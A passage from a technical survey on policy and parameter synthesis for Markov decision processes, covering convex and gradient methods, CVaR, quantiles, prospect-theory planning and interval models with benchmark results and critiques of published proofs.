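The combined method solved 23 of the 26 problems in the 2018 comparison. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which tests many parameter values and moves them towards the best ones found, solved 18. Solvers that use the exact constraints solved two. CCP had difficulty when the limit was close to the best achievable value or when the optimal parameters were very small.

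### Linear steps within a trust region

The journal version (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021, *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*) adds sequential convex programming (SCP). SCP replaces the whole product yz with its tangent plane, ŷẑ + ŷ(z − ẑ) + ẑ(y − ŷ). Each step is then a linear program, which is usually faster to solve than the quadratic problem in CCP.

The tangent plane can underestimate the product, so a solution that meets the limit in the linear program may violate it in the model. For example, the tangent plane at (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.15 for y = z = 0.4, where the product is 0.16 and the CCP bound is 0.17.

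SCP limits this error with a trust region, which allows each transition probability and state value to change by at most a certain factor. After each step, the model checker computes the true value. If the value improved, the method accepts the new parameters and enlarges the region. If not, it keeps the old parameters and tries again in a smaller region. Zero slack could in principle certify a CCP solution, but SCP needs the model checker for correctness.

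Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge, because they always improve and lie between 0 and 1. In the same proposition, they claim that the parameters converge too, but their proof does not show this, nor does it show that the limit is a local optimum. They knew of no convergence rate for CCP on this problem, because its constraints are non-convex. The 2025 analysis of convex majorisation schemes bounds the number of iterations for such constraints, but only if the search starts strictly inside them, which here would require parameters that already meet the specification.

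### Policies under partial observation

The same method can compute policies for a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a policy can depend only on observations, and several states may share the same observation. Suppose a robot passes two junctions that look the same and must turn left at the first and right at the second. A memoryless policy must turn left with the same probability v at both. It succeeds with probability v(1 − v), which is at most 0.25, and a deterministic memoryless policy always fails. With one bit of memory to record that it has passed the first junction, the robot can succeed every time.

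Treating the unknown action probabilities of a memoryless policy as parameters turns a POMDP into a parametric Markov chain. States with the same observation share parameters. For a finite-memory policy, the construction pairs each state with each memory mode and adds parameters for changing the mode. More memory can improve the policy, but it enlarges the problem. Adding memory to a drone model increased the number of states from 4,179 to 32,403 and the number of parameters from 1,053 to 12,286.

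Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* that partial observability no longer matters once the policy is fixed. The model checker then only has to analyse the Markov chain that the policy induces. Finding the best policy with unlimited memory is undecidable in general, and a search limited to a fixed amount of memory may miss better policies.

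### Complexity

Even with fixed memory, shared parameters make the problem hard. In 2019, Winkler, Junges, Pérez and Katoen studied the complexity of reachability in parametric MDPs. Cubuktepe and colleagues report that deciding whether suitable parameters exist is complete for the existential theory of the reals (ETR), which makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is therefore NP-hard and solvable in polynomial space.

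Interval models are easier because the probabilities in different states can vary independently. In the robot example, each junction would have its own probability of turning left, and the best choice would be 1 at the first and 0 at the second.

The complexity explains why a heuristic search with a reliable check is useful. The check is fast because it involves a single MDP, but there is no comparably fast way to confirm that no parameters work. Quatmann and colleagues address that question separately by solving a series of stochastic games, which can prove that no suitable parameters exist.

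### Run times and the satellite case

In 2021, Cubuktepe and colleagues compared the methods with a limit of 1,200 seconds and 32 GB of memory. In these selected results, a dash means that the method found no solution within these limits:

| Model | States | Parameters | Requirement | SCP | CCP | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 20,999 | 2 | probability ≤ 0.1 | 6 s | 180 s | 2 s |
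| Ethernet | 7,958 | 26 | expected cost ≤ 68.4 | – | 37 s | not supported |
| Maze | 1,303 | 590 | expected cost ≤ 5.3 | 7 s | 152 s | – |
| Drone, memoryless | 4,179 | 1,053 | probability ≥ 0.95 | 3 s | 177 s | – |
| Drone, with memory | 32,403 | 12,286 | probability ≥ 0.95 | 96 s | – | – |
| Satellite, memoryless | 6,265 | 231 | probability ≥ 0.9 | 14 s | – | – |
| Satellite, with memory | 31,325 | 2,555 | probability ≥ 0.995 | 239 s | – | – |
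| Satellite, finer time steps | 217,561 | 10,042 | probability ≥ 0.995 | 370 s | – | – |

PSO is usually fastest with two parameters. With hundreds of parameters, it solved only some of the easier problems. For example, it took 167 seconds on average to find a maze policy with an expected cost of at most 14, while SCP took 1 second. PSO found no policy with an expected cost of at most 10. SCP is usually much faster than CCP, but on the Ethernet model it converged to a local optimum that did not meet the strictest limit.

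In the satellite model, a spacecraft has to complete an orbit without hitting other objects. It can follow any of 36 natural trajectories without using fuel, or switch to a nearby one. A switch succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a different nearby trajectory. The spacecraft receives an observation only every ten time steps.

With 200 time steps per trajectory, SCP found a memoryless policy with a success probability of at least 0.9, but none with at least 0.95 before the time limit. With memory, it found a policy that reached 0.995. This policy also took a shorter route, averaging 215 steps instead of 402, and used about half as much fuel for switching.

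With 8,000 time steps per trajectory, even a memoryless policy had a collision probability below 0.001. This result depends on the assumed 0.9 chance of a successful switch, which the model checker does not test. The search took about six minutes whether the model had 2,248 or 10,042 parameters.

The trust region settings also affect the run time. For one satellite problem, different settings produced run times between 109 and 463 seconds, although all led to a solution.

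### Gradient descent

Heck and colleagues replace the convex problems with gradient descent. For fixed parameters, one system of linear equations gives the value of every state. Differentiating these equations gives another linear system for each parameter:

∂x(s) = Σ_s′ (∂P(s, s′) · x(s′) + P(s, s′) · ∂x(s′)).

In the chain at v = 0.5, the derivative is 1 at s₂, 0 at s₁ and 0.25 at s₀, so a small reduction in v lowers the probability of a fault. The calculation doesn't use the formula v²(1 − v), which is important when the corresponding formula for a model would be too large to write down.

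The best variant in their experiments uses only the sign of each derivative, together with momentum from previous steps. If a parameter leaves its allowed range, the method moves it back to the boundary. If the search reaches a local optimum that does not meet the specification, it starts again from a random point.

This variant was faster than PSO on every benchmark and often at least ten times as fast as the convex-optimisation method in PROPhESY, though the convex method was faster on the samplerocks problems. The comparison somewhat favours gradient descent. Heck and colleagues had to estimate the optimal values for some benchmarks by running gradient descent several times, so the limits on those benchmarks were values it was already known to reach. Its advantage remained when they relaxed the limits by 20%.

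Gradient descent also uses values computed on the actual model to decide when to stop. A user can therefore choose the search method by speed, as long as the final check is reliable. The experiments used floating-point arithmetic, so a formal proof would need a final check with exact arithmetic or error bounds.

### Policies for uncertain models

*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) extends CCP to POMDPs whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere within given intervals. The policy must satisfy the specification for every probability distribution within those intervals, which leads to infinitely many constraints.

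For each state and action, the possible distributions form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Imposing the constraints at the corners is enough. For example, if a sensor is correct with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 and wrong otherwise, the corners are (0.90, 0.10) and (0.95, 0.05). The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states, but most benchmark models have only a few next states per action.

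The check must also cover the whole range, so after each CCP step, robust value iteration computes the policy's worst-case result. Suilen and colleagues wrote their own program for this.

Their largest case is an aircraft that must avoid an intruder for 40 seconds. The model has 175,861 states and 1,905 observations. The table shows the optimisation time for different required probabilities of avoiding a collision:

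| Required probability | Sensor accuracy 0.95 | Accuracy 0.90 to 0.95 | Accuracy 0.75 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | none found |
| 0.97 | 340 s | none found | none found |

The failures may reflect a real limit of the aircraft's sensors, but also a local optimum or the restriction to memoryless policies.

### Coherent risk with constraints

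The methods for parametric models use risk-neutral specifications. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) uses difference-of-convex programming for nested coherent risk. The planner minimises the risk of one discounted cost c, such as damage from obstacles, while keeping the risk of another cost d, such as fuel use, within a budget B.

Their method puts a price λ ≥ 0 on fuel and solves

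maximise V(s₀) − λB
subject to V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + λ · d(s, a) + β · ρ(V(s′)) for every state s and action a,

where β is the discount factor and ρ is the one-step risk of the next state's value. If ρ is the expectation, this is a linear program and its optimum is the exact minimum cost. For other coherent measures, ρ is convex and stands on the larger side of the inequality, which makes the constraint non-convex. Moving ρ to the other side turns the constraint into a difference of convex functions, and Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem with the DCCP package.

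Any V and λ that satisfy the constraints give a lower bound on the minimum risk. To see why, take a policy with cost risk J and fuel risk D ≤ B. Then

J ≥ J + λ(D − B) ≥ R(c + λd) − λB ≥ V(s₀) − λB,

where R is the nested risk of the combined cost. The first step uses D ≤ B. The second uses positive homogeneity and subadditivity, and the third uses monotonicity. The solver does not need to find the global optimum, although a better solution gives a tighter bound.

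The bound can show that no policy within the budget has a risk below a certain value, but not that the computed policy achieves this value or even stays within the budget. Parameter synthesis with CCP has the opposite limitation, since the check proves that a particular solution works but a failed search does not prove that none exists. To verify the policy, one could fix it and calculate its two nested risks recursively.

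For a fixed λ, value iteration can find the largest V without convex programming, because the right-hand side is monotone and discounted. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that memoryless policies suffice for the usual nested coherent measures. The hard part is finding the best λ, which is a search over one variable when there is a single budget.

The formulation for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also has a flaw. CVaR is itself a minimum over a threshold η, so the constraint on V must hold for every η. Ahmadi and colleagues make η a variable of the optimisation, which requires the constraint to hold for only one value of η. A large enough η then allows V to be arbitrarily large. Their formulation for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a more cautious coherent measure based on exponentials, has a similar problem. The general theorem is unaffected, but if the software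 solved the problems as printed, the reported CVaR and EVaR values are not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

The experiments simulate a rover on three grids. The planner uses the worst 15% of outcomes for CVaR and the same level for EVaR. To test robustness, the simulation moves some obstacles to neighbouring cells with probability 0.2. Each collision rate comes from 100 runs:

| Grid | Expected cost | CVaR | EVaR |
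|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 15 × 15 | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 21% | 5% | 2% |

On the largest grid, the 95% intervals are about 14% to 30% for the expected-cost policy, 2% to 11% for the CVaR policy and 1% to 7% for the EVaR policy. The risk-averse policies are therefore clearly safer in this simulation, but the data do not establish a difference between CVaR and EVaR. All computations took less than 11 seconds.

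The experiments hardly test the fuel constraint. Each move uses 2 units of fuel, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the discounted total cannot exceed 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. The budgets of 50 on the smallest grid and 200 on the largest therefore have no effect. On the middle grid, the budget of 10 allows at most five moves.

Ahmadi and colleagues leave temporal logic specifications to future work. A product of the MDP with an automaton could track progress on a formula, but the discounted cost would still give little weight to late failures. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crash after 100 steps counts about 0.6% as much as an immediate one, though both violate a formula such as "never crash".

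## Algorithms with global guarantees, from quantiles to prospect theory

Proving a property of every policy requires an algorithm that bounds the true optimum. From 2013, model-checking researchers developed such algorithms for quantiles, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), variance and entropic risk, and in 2025 for cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Several of these algorithms replace a non-convex problem with a series of linear programs.

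### Quantiles and percentile queries

A model checker normally takes a cost budget and computes the best probability of reaching the goal within it. In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, Ummels and Baier (2013) studied the inverse problem of finding the smallest budget that achieves a given probability. The idea came from work with an operating systems group, where a typical question is how long a process might have to wait for a shared resource with probability above 0.9. The answer to an existential query is the smallest budget that suffices under at least one policy, which is the smallest value-at-risk (VaR) any policy can achieve. The answer to a universal query is the smallest budget that suffices under all policies.

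Suppose a robot has to open a stuck door and can try repeatedly. A quick push costs 1 and works with probability 0.5, and a careful push costs 2 and works with probability 0.8. With a budget of 1, the best probability of success is 0.5. With 2 it is 0.8, with 3 it is 0.9 and with 4 it is 0.96, so the smallest budget for a probability of 0.95 is 4. The best action depends on the remaining budget. With 2 left, the robot should push carefully, but with 1 left, only a quick push is within budget. Optimal policies for such queries are deterministic but have to take into account the cost so far.

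The algorithm computes these probabilities by linear programming for one budget after another, so it needs to know when to give up. Ummels and Baier prove a limit for this. If the best probability q without any budget is above the required probability p, an existential query never needs a budget above

k · n · c · mⁿ,

where n is the number of states a run may pass through, c is the largest cost, m is the largest denominator in the transition probabilities, and k is −ln(q − p), rounded up to a whole number and at least 1. With ten states, costs of at most 1, denominators of at most 10, q = 1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 300 billion. The algorithm therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. If p is 0 or 1, a greedy method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time. For Markov chains, the running time is polynomial in the size of the costs themselves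 but not in the number of digits needed to write them down.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) allows several such constraints at once. For example, one policy must keep the time below 10 with probability 0.9 and the energy below 5 with probability 0.8. The constraints have to be checked together, because a policy that meets the first may fail the second. Piribauer and Baier (2024) report in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that the problem is undecidable with several cost functions that can take both positive and negative values.

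### Conditional value-at-risk by linear programming

*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives the first exact, polynomial-time algorithm for CVaR in this setting. A run earns the reward of the first target state it reaches, or 0 if it reaches none. Low rewards are bad, so CVaR is now the average over the lowest fraction p of rewards, and a higher CVaR is better.

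In their example, action a earns 5 with certainty, and action b earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Over the worst 20% of runs, both actions have a CVaR of 5, but a coin flip between them has a CVaR of only 3.75. If b paid 10.5 instead of 10, its CVaR would be 5.25, but a local search could not leave the local optimum "always a".

The algorithm avoids this by guessing the VaR. For each possible reward t, it solves one linear program with three kinds of variable. The first, y(a), is the expected number of times the policy uses action a. The second, x(s), is the probability that the run ends in target state s, and the third, z(s), is the part of x(s) that counts towards the worst fraction p. The constraints are:

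- For every state, the expected number of arrivals, plus 1 for the initial state, equals the expected number of actions taken there plus x(s).
- The probabilities x(s) add up to 1.
- If the reward r(s) is below t, then z(s) = x(s). If it equals t, z(s) can be anything from 0 to x(s). If it is above t, z(s) = 0.
- The values z(s) add up to p.
- Σ z(s) · r(s) ≥ p · c, where c is the required CVaR.
- Σ x(s) · r(s) ≥ e, where e is the required mean.

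All of these are linear when t is fixed. The VaR always equals one of the rewards, so there are at most as many programs as different rewards.

Suppose the planner requires a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 over the worst 5% of runs. Neither action is good enough alone, because a has a mean of 5 and b has a CVaR of 0. Let λ be the probability of choosing b, and consider t = 5. A run earns nothing with probability 0.1λ, so the worst 5% consists of these runs and a further fraction 0.05 − 0.1λ of runs that earn 5. The CVaR constraint becomes 5 · (0.05 − 0.1λ) ≥ 0.05 · 2, which means λ ≤ 0.3. The mean is 5 + 4λ, so λ must be at least 0.25, and every λ between 0.25 and 0.3 works. The programs for t = 0 and t = 10 have no solution.

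The method finds the global optimum because CVaR, for a fixed distribution, is the largest of several linear functions, one for each t. Maximising each function separately and keeping the best result therefore gives the same answer as maximising CVaR. The resulting policy chooses actions in each state with probability proportional to y(a). Such a memoryless randomised policy suffices if every policy reaches a target with probability 1 or if no reward is negative. If CVaR is the only requirement, a deterministic policy suffices, because mixing policies never gives a higher CVaR than the best of them.

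Verifying all policies requires the lowest CVaR instead, which a single linear program can find by minimising the largest of several linear functions. This check must include randomised policies. In the example with the worst 20%, both deterministic policies have a CVaR of 5, but choosing b with probability 8/9 lowers it to about 2.78.

### Long-run averages and several rewards

Křetínský and Meggendorfer extend the method to mean payoff, the average reward per step over an infinite run. A run eventually stays inside one end component, so the algorithm can treat each component as a target whose reward is the best average available there. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but the policies need memory. Suppose the robot repeatedly returns to the choice between a and b, and b can lead to a part of the model it cannot leave. A memoryless policy that sometimes chooses b will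 almost surely end up there. To stay with a in 75% of runs, the robot has to choose at random once and remember the choice. Two memory modes suffice if the policy may switch between them at random. Without random switching, the policy may need exponentially many modes to count steps.

With several reward functions and a CVaR limit on each, the problem becomes NP-hard. In the coin-flip example, a required CVaR of 5 over the worst 20% rules out every mixture of a and b, so the policy has to commit to one of them. The problem is hard because a series of such choices can represent the true-or-false variables of a logical formula. For rewards at the end of a run, the problem is NP-complete. For mean payoff, polynomial space is enough if the limits are on CVaR and means, and exponential space is enough if there are also limits on VaR. As of 2018, the only known algorithm for VaR limits alone was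 exponential, and nobody had shown that the problem is NP-hard.

### Costs that accumulate

A robot that may have to retry many times has infinitely many possible total costs, so an algorithm needs a limit on which ones to try as the VaR. *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) treats CVaR for this case. For each threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the planner has to track the accumulated cost only until it reaches η. After that, every unit of cost counts in full, so the planner can minimise the expected remaining cost.

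If a robot repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has cost 1 and success probability 0.1, the mean cost is 10 and the 90% quantile is 22. About 9.8% of runs are still unsuccessful after 22 attempts, and these take another 10 attempts on average, so the CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is 22 + 0.098 · 10/0.1 ≈ 31.8. In general, the quantile can be exponentially large, and Piribauer and Baier give exponential time as the known bound for optimising CVaR with non-negative weights.

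In 2022, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier studied the mean combined with a penalty on the variance, an objective whose optimal policies can waste money. Suppose a run costs 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and the planner minimises the mean cost plus 0.2 times its variance. The objective is 9 + 0.2 · 9 = 10.8. If the robot wastes 1 whenever the run would have been free, the mean rises to 9.1, but the variance falls to 7.29 and the objective to about 10.56.

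In 2024, Baier, Piribauer and Starke looked for better penalties. Semi-variance, which counts only deviations above the mean cost, can still reward waste. With costs of 100 and 0 in the same example, wasting 1 lowers the objective from 108 to about 107.7, because it raises the mean and so brings it closer to the cost of the expensive runs. The mean absolute deviation never rewards waste if its weight is at most 0.5. Neither does a penalty on costs above a fixed limit, because the robot's behavior does not change the limit.

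Entropic risk is easier to handle because memoryless deterministic policies are optimal for total rewards, even in games against an opponent, as Baier, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and Piribauer showed in 2023. Deciding whether the risk is below a limit is still difficult, because it requires comparing sums of exponentials. If the base of the exponential and all other inputs are rational, the problem reduces to the existential theory of the reals, which can also express parameter synthesis.

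For non-negative costs and rewards, these results give:

| Requirement | Policies that suffice | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| VaR of the total cost | deterministic, with a cost counter | exponential time |
| CVaR of the total cost | deterministic, with a cost counter | exponential time |
| Mean plus variance of the total cost | deterministic, finite memory | at least as hard as any exponential-time problem |
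| Entropic risk of the total cost | deterministic, memoryless | existential theory of the reals, for rational inputs |
| Mean, VaR and CVaR of a final reward | randomised, memoryless | polynomial time |
| Mean, VaR and CVaR of a long-run average | randomised, two memory modes | polynomial time |

### Costs that can rise and fall

The assumption of non-negative costs fails for a battery that discharges and recharges. The running total can then go up and down indefinitely, so a counter with a fixed upper limit is no longer enough. Piribauer and Baier prove that several standard problems then become at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether all terms of a sequence are non-negative when each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous ones. For example, the rule uₙ₊₂ = uₙ₊₁ − uₙ with the first terms 1 and 1 produces 0 and then −1, so the answer is no. Nobody knows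 whether an algorithm can decide this for every rule. Even an algorithm for rules that use six previous terms would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

The affected problems include computing quantiles and CVaR of the total weight, and the probability that the battery never runs out. The proof builds MDPs in which the optimal decisions encode the terms of a sequence, so it depends on the policy having choices to make. In a Markov chain, which has no choices, two of the affected quantities, conditional and partial expectations, can be computed in polynomial time.

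These results do not show that the problems are undecidable, and they concern exact comparisons with a threshold. An algorithm may still approximate the optimum. For example, Piribauer and Baier cite approximation algorithms for the best probability that a counter eventually falls below zero. A specification may therefore be checkable when the optimum is far enough from the threshold, even if no exact algorithm is available.

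### Prospect theory as a search over distributions

Brihaye and colleagues developed the first algorithm with an error bound for static CPT. As in the CVaR algorithm, a run earns the reward of the first target it reaches. If there are k possible outcomes, a policy's CPT value depends only on the k probabilities it gives them. The algorithm therefore describes all the distributions that policies can produce and searches for the one with the highest CPT value.

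The algorithm first ensures that every run ends. If a policy can avoid the targets forever, the algorithm merges the states where this is possible into one and adds an action "stay", which leads to a final state with outcome 0. Staying can be better than reaching a target, for instance when the only target has a reward of −5.

The next step is to treat the probability of each outcome as a separate objective and compute the Pareto frontier, the set of points where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three actions reach two targets with probabilities (0.8, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). Mixing the first and third actions equally gives (0.4, 0.4), which is worse than the second action for both targets. If missing both targets also counts as an objective, the mixture gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the second action gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so neither is at least as good as the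 other on all three objectives. Since the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, every achievable distribution lies on this frontier.

The frontier is a polytope described by the flow constraints from the CVaR algorithm. Every point on it therefore corresponds to a memoryless randomised policy, so more memory cannot improve the CPT value. Randomisation can be necessary, however. In an example from the paper, a run reaches a decision with probability 5/6 and otherwise earns nothing. The safe option earns 2, and the risky one earns 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. With Tversky and Kahneman's functions, the CPT value is about 1.17 for either option but 1.25 if the policy takes the risky one 30% of the time. Randomising also helps with the coupon for a single bet. The safe bet has a CPT value of 11.07, but choosing the risky bet about 4% of the time raises it to about 11.50.

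The last step is the non-convex one. Brihaye and colleagues assume that the CPT value is Lipschitz-continuous in the probabilities, which means that moving the distribution by a distance d changes the value by at most L · d. They give the constant

L = u* · L_w · (2k² + k),

where u* is the largest absolute utility and L_w is the steepest slope of the weighting functions. The algorithm divides the space of distributions into cubes with sides of length ε/(L√k). The diagonal of each cube is then ε/L, so the CPT value varies by at most ε inside it. Testing one achievable distribution per cube and keeping the best gives a value within ε of the optimum. If the algorithm also approximates the frontier to within ε, the total error is at most ε · (1 + L).

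A planner can use the result to rule policies out. Given a threshold v, the algorithm answers yes if the best CPT value is above v + ε and no if it is below v − ε. In between, it may give either answer. Brihaye and colleagues consider an exact answer impossible because the functions produce irrational numbers. They also don't consider it useful, because the functions' parameters are only estimates from experiments.

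A Markov chain has a single distribution, which the algorithm finds by solving linear equations. It then evaluates the distribution's CPT value once, and the whole computation takes polynomial time. For an MDP, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in k, so the problem is in EXPTIME. The problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in k, ε and u*, so the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model when these parameters are fixed.

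The number of outcomes can still make the method impractical. With ten outcomes, a largest utility of 57.5, ε = 0.1 and weighting functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the formula gives more than 10⁵⁵ cubes. Brihaye and colleagues recommend branch and bound, which can discard large regions at once. They leave an implementation to future work, and none appears to exist as of October 2026.

### Two coupons

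In the paper's sequential example, each of two coupons gives a choice between the safe bet (20 euros with probability 0.95, otherwise nothing) and the risky one (50 euros with probability 0.51, −5 with probability 0.44, otherwise nothing). Brihaye and colleagues compare three plans that fix both bets in advance. Their printed CPT values differ from the values their definition gives, again because their pseudocode adds up losses in the wrong order, but the ranking is the same. The last two rows add plans that choose the second bet after seeing the first result.

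| Plan | Mean | CPT, printed | CPT, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 38 | 21.79 | 21.79 |
| One safe, one risky | 42.3 | 21.99 | 21.89 |
| Risky twice | 46.6 | 21.18 | 20.49 |
| Safe, then risky only after winning | 42.1 | – | 23.44 |
| Risky, then risky again only after winning 50 | 44.5 | – | 24.91 |

A risk-neutral planner takes the risky bet twice. Brihaye and colleagues conclude that one safe and one risky bet is best under CPT, but this is true only among the plans in their table. The model's states record the result of the first bet, so a policy can use it to choose the second. The last plan is the best deterministic one. After a win of 50 euros, a loss of 5 only reduces the gain, so loss aversion no longer applies. Randomised plans may do better.

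Nested CPT produces a different plan because it works backwards and evaluates the second coupon on its own. It therefore chooses the safe bet for that coupon, whatever happened on the first. That bet is worth a sure 15.4 euros, which makes a possible loss on the first coupon less severe, so the nested plan starts with the risky bet. This plan has a static CPT value of 21.89, well below 24.91.

Both readings are plausible models of a person. The static reading fits someone who judges the day's total winnings. Such a person would still choose the risky bet after winning 50 euros, because the CPT value of the total is 40.9 with the risky bet and 39.8 with the safe one. The nested reading fits someone who counts the 50 euros as already theirs and judges the next bet separately. That person would abandon a static plan halfway. A planner who wants to predict behaviour must therefore find out when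 people reset their reference point, which the theory does not determine.

### A gap in the error bound

The error bound needs a finite slope L_w. Brihaye and colleagues state in their appendix that the weighting functions are Lipschitz-continuous because they are monotonic and bounded. This does not follow, since the square root is monotonic and bounded on [0, 1] but has infinite slope at 0. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, which the paper uses in its examples, behaves like p^0.61 near 0 and has infinite slope at both 0 and 1. L_w is therefore infinite for this function, and the printed proof provides no grid.

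A weaker property, Hölder continuity, repairs the proof. The numerator of the weighting function, p^0.61, changes by at most |p − q|^0.61 between two probabilities p and q. The denominator depends smoothly on a sum that changes by no more than the same amount and is always at least 1. Together these facts give

|w⁺(p) − w⁺(q)| ≤ 2.64 · |p − q|^0.61.

The function for losses satisfies a similar inequality with the exponent 0.69. A fine enough grid therefore still achieves any desired error, but reducing the error tenfold requires shrinking each side of a cube by a factor of about 44 instead of 10. The problem remains in EXPTIME and fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponent in the running time grows only by a constant factor.

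This repair does not cover every weighting function. The one that Cubuktepe and Topcu used in 2018 rises so steeply near 0 that it is not Hölder-continuous for any exponent. An uneven grid works for both. Order the outcomes as o₁ < o₂ < … and write the CPT value in layers:

Σ_gains (u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)) · w⁺(P(X ≥ oᵢ)) − Σ_losses (u(oᵢ₊₁) − u(oᵢ)) · w⁻(P(X ≤ oᵢ)).

This formula depends only on the cumulative probabilities, each of which is linear in the flow variables. The algorithm can divide each probability's range into intervals over which the weight rises by the same amount δ, rather than into intervals of equal length. A cell consists of one interval for each cumulative probability. Within a cell, the CPT value varies by at most δ times the difference between the highest and lowest utility, however steep the weighting function is. A linear program can test whether a cell contains an achievable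 distribution.

This argument needs only continuous, increasing weighting functions, so the complexity results hold despite the gap in the proof. It also reduces the number of cells. For the two coupons, which have ten possible totals, an error of 0.1 requires at most about 10²⁶ cells. That is still far too many to test one by one, but evaluating the CPT formula with the highest gain probabilities and the lowest loss probabilities in a cell gives a simple upper bound for that cell, which branch and bound can use. The convex-concave procedure could supply a good first policy, since the formula has the same layered form as the problems in the 2018 method.

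### Temporal formulas as outcomes

Static CPT does not change the choice of policy for a single temporal logic formula. With several formulas, the planner can give each combination of satisfied formulas its own value. For a courier robot with the formulas "never enter the hazard zone" and "eventually deliver the parcel", these values might be 10 if both hold, 0 if the robot stays safe without delivering, −5 if it delivers the parcel but enters the hazard zone, and −20 if neither holds.

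The construction takes the product of the MDP with an automaton for each formula. For each end component, it adds a "stay" action that leads to a target whose value is that of the best combination available inside the component. The resulting problem has finitely many final outcomes, so both the CVaR and the CPT algorithms apply. Brihaye and colleagues use the same kind of construction for mean payoff.

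The number of outcomes can double with each formula, so five formulas may produce 32 outcomes. This barely affects the CVaR algorithm, which solves one linear program per value, but is a serious problem for CPT. If only the number of satisfied formulas matters, five formulas produce just six outcomes.

Accumulated costs do not fit this scheme directly, because they can take infinitely many values. If costs are non-negative integers, the model can record the total up to a limit and treat all higher totals as one outcome. Grouping the totals into a few ranges keeps k small but ignores differences within a range.

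### Discounted sums in 2026

Discounted costs and rewards are difficult for a different reason. Their sum is bounded but can take infinitely many values, some extremely close to the threshold being checked. For infinite runs, the algorithm of Randour and colleagues can leave cases near the threshold undecided. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) shows how to decide these cases too when the discount factor is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

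The automaton of Bertrand and colleagues reads the rewards one by one and determines which of several ranges contains the discounted sum. For each boundary between ranges, it tracks a target, which is what the remaining rewards must add up to, after discounting, for the total to equal the boundary. Take a discount factor of 1/2, rewards between −1 and 1, and a boundary of 1.5. If the first reward is 1, the target becomes 2 · (1.5 − 1) = 1. If the next reward is −1, the target becomes 2 · (1 + 1) = 4. The remaining rewards can add up to at most 2, so the total will stay below the boundary. Targets within reach have bounded denominators, so there are only finitely many. Bertrand and colleagues also show that the number of states grows only linearly with the number of ranges, whereas combining a separate automaton for each boundary would make it grow exponentially.

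When the utility is constant on each range, the product of this automaton with an MDP yields a finite-memory policy that exactly maximises expected utility. When the utility has bounded slopes and finitely many jumps, for example at a budget limit, the problem can be solved to within any chosen ε. The running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits, and the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely.

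The condition on the discount factor excludes common choices such as 0.95. For such factors, some rational boundaries have no automaton of this kind. Where one exists, its ranges could also serve as the outcomes for static CPT, which would extend the 2025 algorithm to discounted sums.

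## Learned models and learned policies

The algorithms for quantiles, CVaR and CPT all require known transition probabilities. Engineers often have to estimate these probabilities from data, or they get a policy from reinforcement learning instead of a solver. A guarantee based on an estimated model holds only with a stated confidence, and for many temporal logic formulas no fixed amount of data is enough for every environment. A model checker can analyse a trained policy like any other if it has a model of the environment.

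### From samples to an interval model

Suppose an engineer tries each of the robot's three actions 1,000 times. The direct route reaches the goal 900 times, the trip to the charger succeeds 950 times, and the trip from there to the goal succeeds 960 times. These frequencies match the probabilities in the earlier example, but the engineer can't know that.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. After n trials, the frequency is within

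√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true probability, except with probability at most δ. To keep the total chance of an error at 5%, the engineer allows each of the three estimates δ = 0.05/3. The margin is then 0.049.

| Action | Outcome | Frequency | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | goal | 0.90 | 0.851 to 0.949 |
| charge | charger | 0.95 | 0.901 to 0.999 |
| continue | goal | 0.96 | 0.911 to 1 |

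An MDP with intervals in place of probabilities is an interval MDP. It stands for the set of all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie in the intervals. Robust value iteration computes the best result that a policy can guarantee across this set:

x(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ_s′ P(s′) · x(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions that the intervals for s and a allow. The inner minimum is easy to find. The algorithm first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remainder, starting with the worst state. Suppose three next states have values 1, 0.5 and 0, with intervals 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.2. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, the worst state takes 0.15 and the middle one takes 0.10, which gives a value of 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.7.

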